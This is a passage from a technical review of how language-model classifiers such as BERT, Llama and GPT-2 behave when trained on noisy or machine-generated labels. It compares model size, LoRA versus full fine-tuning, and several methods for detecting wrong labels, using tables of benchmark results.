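Labelling training data with a language model costs far less than paying annotators. The GPT-3.5 labels above were the worst of the six sets, mostly because the model marked many ordinary nouns as names. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes. But a language model's errors will tend to follow a pattern, since the same model processes every text in the same way.

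In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT on labels generated by language models for four tasks. They tested five labelling models on one task, SemEval, which involves classifying how two things in a sentence are related (nine categories, 1,749 training examples). For comparison, they also artificially flipped half of the correct labels. The last column shows BERT's accuracy with SiDyP, their proposed method for handling noise.

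| Source of the SemEval labels | Accuracy of the source | Plain BERT | BERT with SiDyP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 42.7% | 49.3% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 47.5% | 51.6% | 64.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52.7% | 60.3% | 71.7% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 55.2% | 54.8% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4o | 56.5% | 58.6% | 66.9% |
| 164 rules written by experts | 82.5% | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| Symmetric flips | 50% | 65.1% | 74.3% |
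| Flips that depend on the text | 50% | 59.8% | 73.2% |
| Single-flip | 50% | 41.0% | 59.6% |

Plain BERT did better with symmetric flips than with labels from any of the five language models, although three of those models were right more than half the time. It did worst with single flips, as the majority condition suggests it should at a 50% noise rate. Llama-3.1-405B labelled more accurately than the smaller Llama model, but BERT scored 5.5 points lower with the 405B model's labels, so the pattern of the errors must matter as well as their number.

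On the other three tasks, plain BERT came within three points of Llama-3-70B, which had labelled its training data:

| Task | Llama-3-70B itself | Plain BERT | BERT with SiDyP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding numerical claims in financial text (2 categories) | 89.9% | 90.5% | 93.6% |
| Sorting questions by type (6 categories) | 81.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Sorting newsgroup posts by topic (20 categories) | 74.0% | 71.2% | 72.7% |

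SiDyP tries to recover the true labels from texts with similar meanings:

1. Fine-tune BERT on the noisy labels and record how the vector of each text moves during training. Texts whose vectors stay far from others with the same label are suspect.
2. For each text, look at the labels of its nearest neighbours among the unsuspicious texts. If they nearly all agree, take their label. Otherwise keep a short list of candidates with weights.
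3. Train a diffusion model, which starts from random numbers and refines them step by step, to produce the true label from the text and the noisy label. A candidate gains weight when the model's output agrees with it.

It beat plain BERT in every row of both tables, by 8 to 13 points on SemEval with language-model labels but only by 1.5 to 4 points on the other tasks. The method works if the wrong labels are a minority among a text's neighbours, so it should fail on errors that cover a whole cluster. On the newsgroup posts, Llama-3-70B was still more accurate than the classifier trained on its labels, so a team that can afford to run Llama on every new post would do better to skip the fine-tuning.

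Khan and Misri had Qwen3.8-27B write messages to fit a given answer, instead of labelling existing texts. The same model then read each message without being shown the intended answer, and they discarded the message if the model's answer differed from the intended one. This removes many errors, but not those that the model repeats when it reads the message.

To estimate how many errors remain, they had a language model from another family label the 1,065 test messages. It disagreed with 3.5% of the labels. Those messages seem to be harder, since the fine-tuned encoder got 40% of them wrong, compared with 12% of the rest. In multiple-choice questions, the second labeller chose the most tempting wrong option in 16 of 33 disagreements, compared with about nine expected from random choice among the wrong options. The disagreements look partly like random flips and partly like confusions between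 similar options.

Khan and Misri estimated that such errors, if they affected 3.5% of the training labels, would lower accuracy by 0.1 points if they were random flips and by 1.3 points if they were between easily confused classes. At this error rate, the number of examples therefore matters more than the label errors. Their encoder needed about 860 correctly labelled messages to reach 82% accuracy, and about 2,150 messages when 20% of the labels were wrong at random. Both message counts are rough because they were linearly interpolated between a few training runs.

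### Which pre-trained model copes best

Of these studies, only Huang and colleagues' compared the accuracy of several pre-trained models. Under label flips that copied annotators' confusions, RoBERTa lost little accuracy, as it did on NoisywikiHow, but the two rankings of models did not clearly agree otherwise.

Chong and colleagues measured how well each of 13 models' losses, including those of versions of BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet, DeBERTa and GPT, could be used to find the 5% of labels in TweetNLP that were wrong. Models with a lower loss on the task itself found wrong labels more precisely, and so did models with higher scores on GLUE, a general test of language understanding. The GPT models improved with size much as the others did, despite their disadvantage in classification. This suggests that general ability matters more than the pre-training objective, at least for finding errors. The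 results don't establish which model stays most accurate after training on wrong labels.

On TweetNLP, with about 20% of labels wrong through human error, DeBERTa-v3-base scored 82% and BERT 74.5%. These scores come from two studies that selected the wrong labels in different ways and used different amounts of training data, so the gap might have nothing to do with the models.

Pre-training seems to protect less against natural errors than against random ones. Merdjanovska and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the better of the two crowd-labelled sets, once from pre-trained weights and once from random ones. In both cases it fitted the noisy labels from the start. Tänzer and colleagues found that when errors are random, pre-trained BERT does not fit the wrong labels for several epochs. DistilRoBERTa behaved like the much larger XLM-RoBERTa, fitting natural errors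 immediately and simulated ones late.

### One noise rate and a doubtful truth

Natural datasets usually have a single noise rate. The Hausa labels are 50% wrong, the Yorùbá labels 33% and the *AlleNoise* labels 15%. These results can't be combined into one curve of accuracy against noise, because the datasets also differ in language, size and number of categories. Merdjanovska and colleagues have six noise rates for the same sentences, but each comes from a different labeller. Training on their knowledge-base labels (31% noise) and on the crowd's majority-vote labels (37%) led to almost the same F1. The extra noise may have done little harm, or the crowd's errors may be easier for a model to resist.

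Researchers can create intermediate noise rates by correcting some of the errors, as Chong and colleagues did in effect when they adopted only some of the annotators' disagreements. The shape of the accuracy curve depends on which errors they correct first. Correcting at random keeps the mixture of errors the same, while correcting one worker at a time removes each worker's habitual errors in turn.

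The true labels can be uncertain too. Chong and colleagues had crowd workers re-check 1,310 IMDB reviews that an earlier method had flagged as possibly mislabelled. Workers in the earlier study had judged 173 of them clearly mislabelled. The re-check, which used stricter checks on the workers, confirmed only 105 of those 173 judgements and found that 24 of the original labels were right. For Amazon product reviews, it confirmed 142 of 302 such judgements and found that 117 of the original labels were right. When experts labelled 100 of the reviews, they agreed with one another on only 79%.

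Some "errors" are matters of interpretation. One SNLI pair describes children in a classroom watching a woman at the front, and then claims that she is teaching them. The official label is that the claim doesn't follow, so a label that it does follow counts as noise. Merdjanovska and colleagues count 16.2% of the original expert labels in the German part of their benchmark as wrong, but many of these reflect a change in the guidelines, which stopped treating adjectives derived from names as names. A model that follows the older rule loses accuracy on the newer test labels even though it hasn't learned anything false.

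Such doubts matter most when the differences between models are small. A model that learns the annotators' conventions more faithfully than another will seem more affected by noise if experts with other conventions write the test labels. Khan and Misri's test labels have the opposite bias, because the language model that produced them also produced the training labels. Its consistent errors therefore appear in both sets, and an encoder that learns them loses no measured accuracy.

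## Model size and how much of the model is trained

Larger models are usually more accurate, but there is little evidence that they lose less accuracy to wrong labels. The share of weights updated in fine-tuning matters more, at least when training runs long. When 60% of the labels in a set of banking questions were randomly flipped, BERT ended training 19 points more accurate if fine-tuning updated about 0.1% of its weights rather than all of them. At the best point of training, the gap was under four points.

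Size and training method are easy to confuse with architecture, because researchers often train small models in full and large ones in part.

### Three decoders, from 124 million to 7 billion parameters

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) did this with GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B. Each model trained for three epochs on 10,000 Yelp reviews and learned to write the sentiment after each one. GPT-2 updated every weight. The other two used QLoRA, a memory-saving version of LoRA (explained below), which trains a small add-on. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 correctly labelled test reviews:

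| Model | Weights trained | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped | Drop at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | All | 91.33% | 90.72% | 88.82% | 75.51% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion | Add-on of rank 8 | 94.41% | 90.71% | 81.62% | 57.72% | 36.7 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | Add-on of rank 32 | 94.12% | 91.62% | 95.12% | 85.13% | 9.0 |

The largest model lost the least at 40%, but Qwen2 is four times the size of GPT-2 and lost more than twice as much.

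Llama-2's score at 30% label noise is irregular, a point higher than with clean labels and ten points higher than at 40%. On question answering, its score at 30% is unusually low instead. Its F1 was 85.7 with correct answers, 52.2 when 30% of the training answers were wrong, and 73.9 when 40% were.

Repeated runs suggest that chance plays a large part. Three more runs of Llama-2 on the reviews with 40% flips scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%, although clean training gave 94.0% to 94.5% each time. The four runs, including the original, average 72.9%, which is below GPT-2's single score. Random guessing between the two sentiments would score about 50%, so the run that scored 27.2% either gave many answers that matched neither label or gave the wrong label more often than the right one. The study reports no repeat runs for GPT-2 or Qwen2, so their drops could be just as unstable.

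Accuracy also depended on which labels were flipped. GPT-2 fell 15.8 points, to 75.5%, when the flipped labels were on reviews selected for their influence on the model, and 9.0 points, to 82.3%, when they were on reviews chosen at random. That difference is as large as the one between GPT-2 and Llama-2 in the table. The models also trained with different batch sizes, so the number of updates was roughly 940 for GPT-2, 375 for Qwen2 and 1,875 for Llama-2.

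Wrong labels did far more harm than damaged text. Adding typing or grammar errors to 40% of the reviews lowered no model's score by more than half a point. On English-to-French translation, replacing 40% of the reference translations with unrelated sentences lowered Llama-2's BLEU score (a measure of overlap with a reference translation) only from 52.0 to 50.4. The unrelated sentences all differ from one another, so the model has no shared error to learn from them, whereas a flipped review always gets the opposite sentiment label.

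### Where the damage shows inside the model

The same study compared models trained on wrong labels with models trained on correct ones, layer by layer. For sentiment, it measured how much information each layer held by training a simple linear classifier (a probe) on that layer's vectors. For the other two tasks, it used the method that Du and colleagues applied to sums, passing a layer's vector straight to the output layer. This method's score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct first token, so a token ranked first scores 1 and one ranked fourth scores 0.25. Both tests found little information about the task in the early layers and more in the later ones.

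A second measurement, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), shows whether two models arrange the same texts in the same way:

CKA = ‖H̃ᵀH‖² / (‖HᵀH‖ × ‖H̃ᵀH̃‖)

H has one row per test text and one column per coordinate of the layer's vectors, with each column's average subtracted. H̃ is the same table for the model trained on noisy labels, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If three reviews have the values −1, 0 and 1 on a single coordinate in the clean model and 1, 0 and −1 in the noisy model, the CKA is 4/(2 × 2) = 1, because mirroring the values keeps the distances between them the same. If the noisy model instead gives them 1, −2 and 1, the CKA is 0.

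Similarity stayed high in the early layers and usually fell in the later ones, which hold the task information. Two clean runs of the same model with different random seeds had a CKA of at least 0.89, against 0.11 to 0.42 for the noisy models in the same comparison. Noise also changed the representations of texts whose predicted label stayed the same. In the last layer of Qwen2, at 40% noise, the CKA was 0.61 for these reviews and 0.26 for reviews whose prediction changed. Comparing two noisy runs would give a fairer baseline, because Llama-2's accuracy varied so much between noisy runs.

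Attention, the mechanism that weighs the other tokens when a layer computes a token's vector, changed very little. The study measured shifts in these weights and changes in the ranking of the most heavily weighted tokens. The small changes it found were mostly in the early layers of GPT-2 and Qwen2 and the early to middle layers of Llama-2. The study infers that wrong labels mainly alter the feed-forward parts of the layers, which process each token separately, but it did not measure those parts directly.

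Damage that shows in the late layers may start in earlier ones. To test this, Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, fine-tuned BERT and three decoders of similar size on 12 classification tasks with 15% of the labels randomly flipped. They trained for 50 epochs, until the models had memorised the wrong labels. Then they swapped in layers from a model trained on the original labels and counted how many wrong labels the patched model still repeated.

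In most cases, replacing any single layer undid less than 15% of the memorisation. For the two tasks described in detail, undoing it completely required replacing 7 to 10 of the 12 layers. Early layers mattered more than late ones overall, and in a 24-layer model the middle layers also mattered more than the late ones. Each layer seems to move a mislabelled text a little further towards its wrong category, so the shift starts in the early layers and is largest at the end.

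Dankers and Titov also forced memorisation into two known layers to test their methods for locating it. Swapping layers identified the right ones almost every time, while probing did so only a little over 60% of the time. The evidence that damage is confined to task-specific layers comes from probing and similarity, so it is better read as showing where the damage becomes visible.

Architecture made little difference in these experiments. The tasks that led to early memorisation and those that led to late memorisation were largely the same across the four models, with an average rank correlation of 0.85 (1 is a perfect match), even though BERT is an encoder and the others are decoders.

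### LoRA and the limit on what it can memorise

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the pre-trained weights unchanged and learns a correction to some of the weight tables. A table W₀ with d rows and k columns becomes

W = W₀ + BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Training changes only B and A. The rank r is small, typically 4 to 32, so the correction needs far fewer numbers than the table it corrects.

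*Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (Steele, 2026) argues that the low rank of LoRA's correction limits how many wrong labels a model can memorise. B and A together hold r(d + k) numbers, but r² of them are redundant, because multiplying B by an invertible r-by-r matrix and A by its inverse leaves the product BA unchanged. That leaves r(d + k − r) free parameters. If each training example imposes at least one independent constraint, then any set of more than r(d + k − r) examples can be labelled in some way that no rank-r correction can fit.

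DistilBERT has tables of 768 by 768 for the "query" and "value" steps of attention, and Steele applies LoRA to both in each of its six layers:

| What training changes | Free parameters in one table | In all 12 tables |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 4 | 4 × (768 + 768 − 4) = 6,128 | 73,536 |
| Rank 16 | 16 × (768 + 768 − 16) = 24,320 | 291,840 |
| The full tables | 768 × 768 = 589,824 | 7,077,888 |

A rank-4 update to one weight matrix could not fit every possible set of labels for 10,000 examples. Updating the full matrix would provide 59 free parameters per example.

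The result assumes a single weight table acting directly on inputs in general position (with no special alignments among them), whereas a transformer combines many corrected tables with nonlinear layers. It also counts each requirement as an equation, but classification only needs the recorded category to score highest. That is an inequality, and one parameter can satisfy thousands of inequalities that point the same way. Steele accepts that real capacity may therefore be higher and recommends reading the bound qualitatively.

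The theorem also shows only that there is some labelling the model cannot fit. It does not show that the model cannot fit the labels in a particular dataset, or that a model with too little capacity will fail to fit the wrong labels rather than the hard but correct ones.

Steele's experiments are consistent with the general idea. After 50 epochs on AG-News, models trained at every rank from 2 to 64 fitted more than 99% of the training labels when all the labels were correct. With noisy labels, models at ranks 2 and 4 stayed visibly short of 100%, while those at ranks 32 and 64 came close to it even at 40% noise.

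A second theorem says that the best rank falls as noise rises, in proportion to

(n / (d(1 + η)))^(1/(2α + 1)),

where n is the number of examples, η the noise rate and α a measure of how well a low rank captures the true pattern. Steele considers values of α between 1 and 2 typical. For α = 1, going from clean labels to 40% noise multiplies the best rank by (1/1.4)^(1/3), or 0.89, so a best rank of 8 would become about 7. The formula therefore gives little reason to choose a much lower rank for noisy data.

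Steele leaves a comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning to future work. In support of LoRA's advantage, Steele cites *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). Its results on forgetting concern abilities a model loses when it trains on code or mathematics, which is a different problem from label noise.

### Partial training on BERT

*Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2024) compares training all of BERT-base with four partial methods, using 20 epochs and a learning rate tuned for each method. The partial methods are adapters, which insert small extra layers; BitFit, which trains only the bias terms (constants that each layer adds); prompt tuning, which trains extra input vectors; and LoRA at rank 4. The table shows accuracy on BANKING77, a set of customer questions in 77 categories. "Late" accuracy is the average over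 the last few epochs, which is close to final accuracy.

| Method | Share of weights trained | Clean labels | 60% symmetric, peak | 60% symmetric, late | 40% single-flip, peak | 40% single-flip, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 92.9% | 78.2% | 58.5% | 66.9% | 54.6% |
| Adapter | 0.455% | 92.7% | 80.9% | 67.1% | 65.3% | 56.2% |
| LoRA | 0.111% | 93.0% | 81.9% | 77.5% | 64.5% | 61.8% |
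| BitFit | 0.078% | 92.5% | 80.1% | 76.5% | 66.7% | 62.4% |
| Prompt tuning | 0.024% | 91.9% | 83.2% | 77.2% | 61.6% | 58.9% |

Training only part of the model barely changes accuracy when the labels are clean, and it greatly reduces the accuracy lost during long training on randomly flipped labels. Under single-flip noise, its advantage late in training is smaller, and all four partial methods have lower peak accuracy than full fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues also tested label errors that depend on the text, using SST-5, a set of film reviews graded from very negative to very positive. At a 60% noise rate, LoRA's peak accuracy was 44.2%, against 44.8% for full fine-tuning, and its accuracy late in training was only 0.9 points higher.

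Partial training also makes correct labels harder to fit when the data is noisy. Kim and colleagues tracked the training loss separately for correct and wrong labels on SST-5 with 60% random flips. The partial methods fitted the wrong labels poorly, but they also fitted the correct ones much worse than when they trained on the correct examples alone. Wrong labels interfere with learning the correct ones when a model has few trainable parameters, whereas full fine-tuning can fit both.

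Kim and colleagues explain this by limited capacity, but the counting argument does not account for it. SST-5 has 8,544 training sentences. LoRA at rank 4, applied to two weight matrices in each of BERT's 12 layers, trains about 147,000 parameters, or 17 per sentence. Even prompt tuning trains about 26,000. The theorem does not rule out memorisation in either case, so part of the protection probably comes from how slowly these methods fit odd examples rather than from an absolute limit.

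Their remedy, CleaR, mainly sends examples that seem correctly labelled through the trained parts of the model. It uses the previous epoch's losses to estimate the probability that each label is right. At each layer, the example passes through the trained part with that probability and otherwise bypasses it, so an example with a 70% probability uses the trained part in about seven layers out of ten. An extra penalty keeps the model's predictions close to its earlier ones.

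With 60% symmetric noise on BANKING77, CleaR raised LoRA's peak accuracy from 81.9% to 84.2% and its late accuracy from 77.5% to 83.5%. On SST-5, with 60% of labels wrong in a way that depended on the text, it added 2.3 points to peak accuracy. The choice of which examples to route matters, since routing them at random cut late accuracy from 48.6% to 40.5% in a test with adapters on SST-5. Neither run in that test used the extra penalty.

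*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* found no such protection from LoRA in GPT-2. With 40% of labels flipped, LoRA scored 73.92% and full fine-tuning 75.51%. The study's conclusion that the training method does not confound its results is too strong, because it checked only one small model on one task, and the gap is close to the sampling error for 1,000 reviews. GPT-2 also trained for only three epochs, while the advantage Kim and colleagues found is largest late in a 20-epoch run.

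### Size with the training method held constant

Kim and colleagues repeated their SST-5 experiment on BERT-large, which has the same design and pre-training objective as BERT-base and three times the parameters. This separates size from method better than the three-decoder study does:

| Model and method | Clean labels | 60% symmetric, peak | 60% symmetric, late | Drop at peak | Drop late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
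| BERT-base, full | 53.4% | 47.9% | 35.5% | 5.5 | 17.9 |
| BERT-large, full | 55.1% | 48.6% | 37.0% | 6.5 | 18.1 |
| BERT-base, LoRA | 53.6% | 48.2% | 46.1% | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| BERT-large, LoRA | 54.5% | 49.8% | 46.1% | 4.7 | 8.4 |

Tripling the model's size changed each accuracy drop by a point or less, which is within the sampling error of a 2,210-sentence test set. Switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA cut the late drop by about 10 points for both sizes.

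Much larger models show little extra resistance to label noise. Yuan, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Weed Out, Then Harvest*, trained several models on TREC, a set of questions sorted into six types, with 20% single-flip noise. A fully fine-tuned BERT scored 93.6%, Llama-3.2-3B 93.9%, Llama-3.1-8B 94.2% and Gemma-2-9B 94.5%. The test set has 500 questions, which is too few to distinguish these scores.

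Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned with LoRA still lost accuracy when labels were flipped between two categories. Yuan and colleagues trained it at rank 32 on 5,099 film reviews from SST-2, and its accuracy fell from 97.0% with clean labels to 86.4% at 20% noise and 64.6% at 40%. At that rank, LoRA's correction to a single 4,096 by 4,096 query matrix has about 261,000 free parameters, or 51 per review, so the capacity bound offers no protection. Full fine-tuning can do better. Khan and Misri updated every weight of their encoder for four epochs and lost only 8.7 points at 40% noise, though on a different task.

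Natural labelling errors seem to affect large and small models alike. On headlines labelled by keyword rules, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.8% in Hausa and 67.0% in Yorùbá. These scores nearly match the rules' own accuracy and are less than three points above those of multilingual BERT, a much smaller model.

### Finding wrong labels with two LoRAs

A model that memorises selectively can also reveal which labels are wrong. Yuan and colleagues' method, Delora, attaches two LoRAs to the same model and steers each towards a different kind of example:

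1. Penalise changes to the "clean" LoRA lightly at first and more heavily later, so that it learns the general pattern early and then stops moving. Do the opposite with the "noisy" LoRA, which is then free to change when memorisation begins.
2. Treat a label as correct if the clean LoRA has a lower loss on it than the noisy one. This gives every example its own threshold. The detector also trains on examples whose recorded label matches GPT-4o's answer and on copies with deliberately wrong labels.
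3. Ask GPT-4o to relabel the suspicious examples, and train a separate classifier on the result.

On SST-2 with 40% random flips, Delora reached 95.8%, compared with 64.6% for plain LoRA. GPT-4o alone scores 91.5% on SST-2, so it may have supplied much of the gain. GPT-4o's own accuracy cannot explain the result on TREC, where it scores 71.4% alone and Delora reached 97.6% with 40% symmetric noise. On the rule-labelled headlines, Delora scored 60.1% in Hausa and 78.6% in Yorùbá, both more than 10 points above plain LoRA. This gain is much larger than earlier methods achieved, but it relies on a strong outside model that had no access to the keyword rules.

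Steele's own detector trains one LoRA at rank 4 and another at rank 16, and flags a label if the higher-rank model fits it much better. With 30% symmetric noise, it found wrong labels with an F1 of 91.1% on AG-News and 79.6% on IMDB. The method did not improve accuracy, which was 91.5% on AG-News with or without it.

The justification for this detector requires the wrong labels to outnumber the free parameters at rank 4 but not at rank 16. AG-News does not meet that condition, whether we count the parameters in one table or in all 12. If training uses about 108,000 stories, as in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, 30% noise gives 32,400 wrong labels. That is more than the number of free parameters in one table at either rank (6,128 at rank 4 and 24,320 at rank 16), and fewer than the number in all 12 tables at either rank (73,536 and 291,840). The detector works, but probably because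 a model memorises faster at a higher rank.

Steele also ran a lightly tuned Delora with DistilBERT on AG-News at 30% noise. It scored 90.3%, below plain LoRA's 91.5%. Using Llama, Yuan and colleagues report 95.3% for Delora at 40% noise, against 88.4% for plain LoRA.

### How far this confounds comparisons of architectures

The training method cannot explain the ranking of the seven models on NoisywikiHow, because Wu and colleagues fine-tuned them all in the same way. Size could explain part of it, since moving from BERT-base to BERT-large added 1.7 points on clean SST-5 labels, more than BART's lead over BERT on NoisywikiHow. But T5, the largest of the seven, trailed all the others except ALBERT, the smallest. ALBERT's low clean score makes its drop hard to interpret. On SST-5, size also changed the drops in accuracy too little to account for the 2.55-point gap between XLNet and BERT, although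 one architecture and one dataset are not enough to rule size out.

Comparisons between studies are much less reliable. On AG-News, Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA scored 96.2% with clean labels, 1.8 points above the peak accuracy of Zhu and colleagues' BERT. With 40% symmetric noise it scored 88.4%, four points below BERT's peak and four points above BERT's accuracy at the end of training, so whether the decoder or the encoder looks more robust depends on which BERT score is used.

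*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) found that, on GPT-2, full fine-tuning with a lower learning rate could learn more and forget less than LoRA, but LoRA seemed to forget less when a single rate was chosen for the best learning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that some settings of LoRA's learning rate and scale (the factor that multiplies its correction) made it forget more than full fine-tuning, with almost the same accuracy on the new task. Neither result concerns wrong labels, but both show that a gap between training methods can come from the settings.

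GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama-2 differ in size, pre-training text, share of weights trained, LoRA rank and number of updates, and results from repeated Llama-2 runs span 68 points. Their different drops in accuracy are therefore almost no evidence about architecture. Researchers could isolate the effect of architecture better by training each of the matched Ettin encoders and decoders both in full and with LoRA. Kim and colleagues trained BERT both ways at two sizes, but that comparison covers only one architecture.
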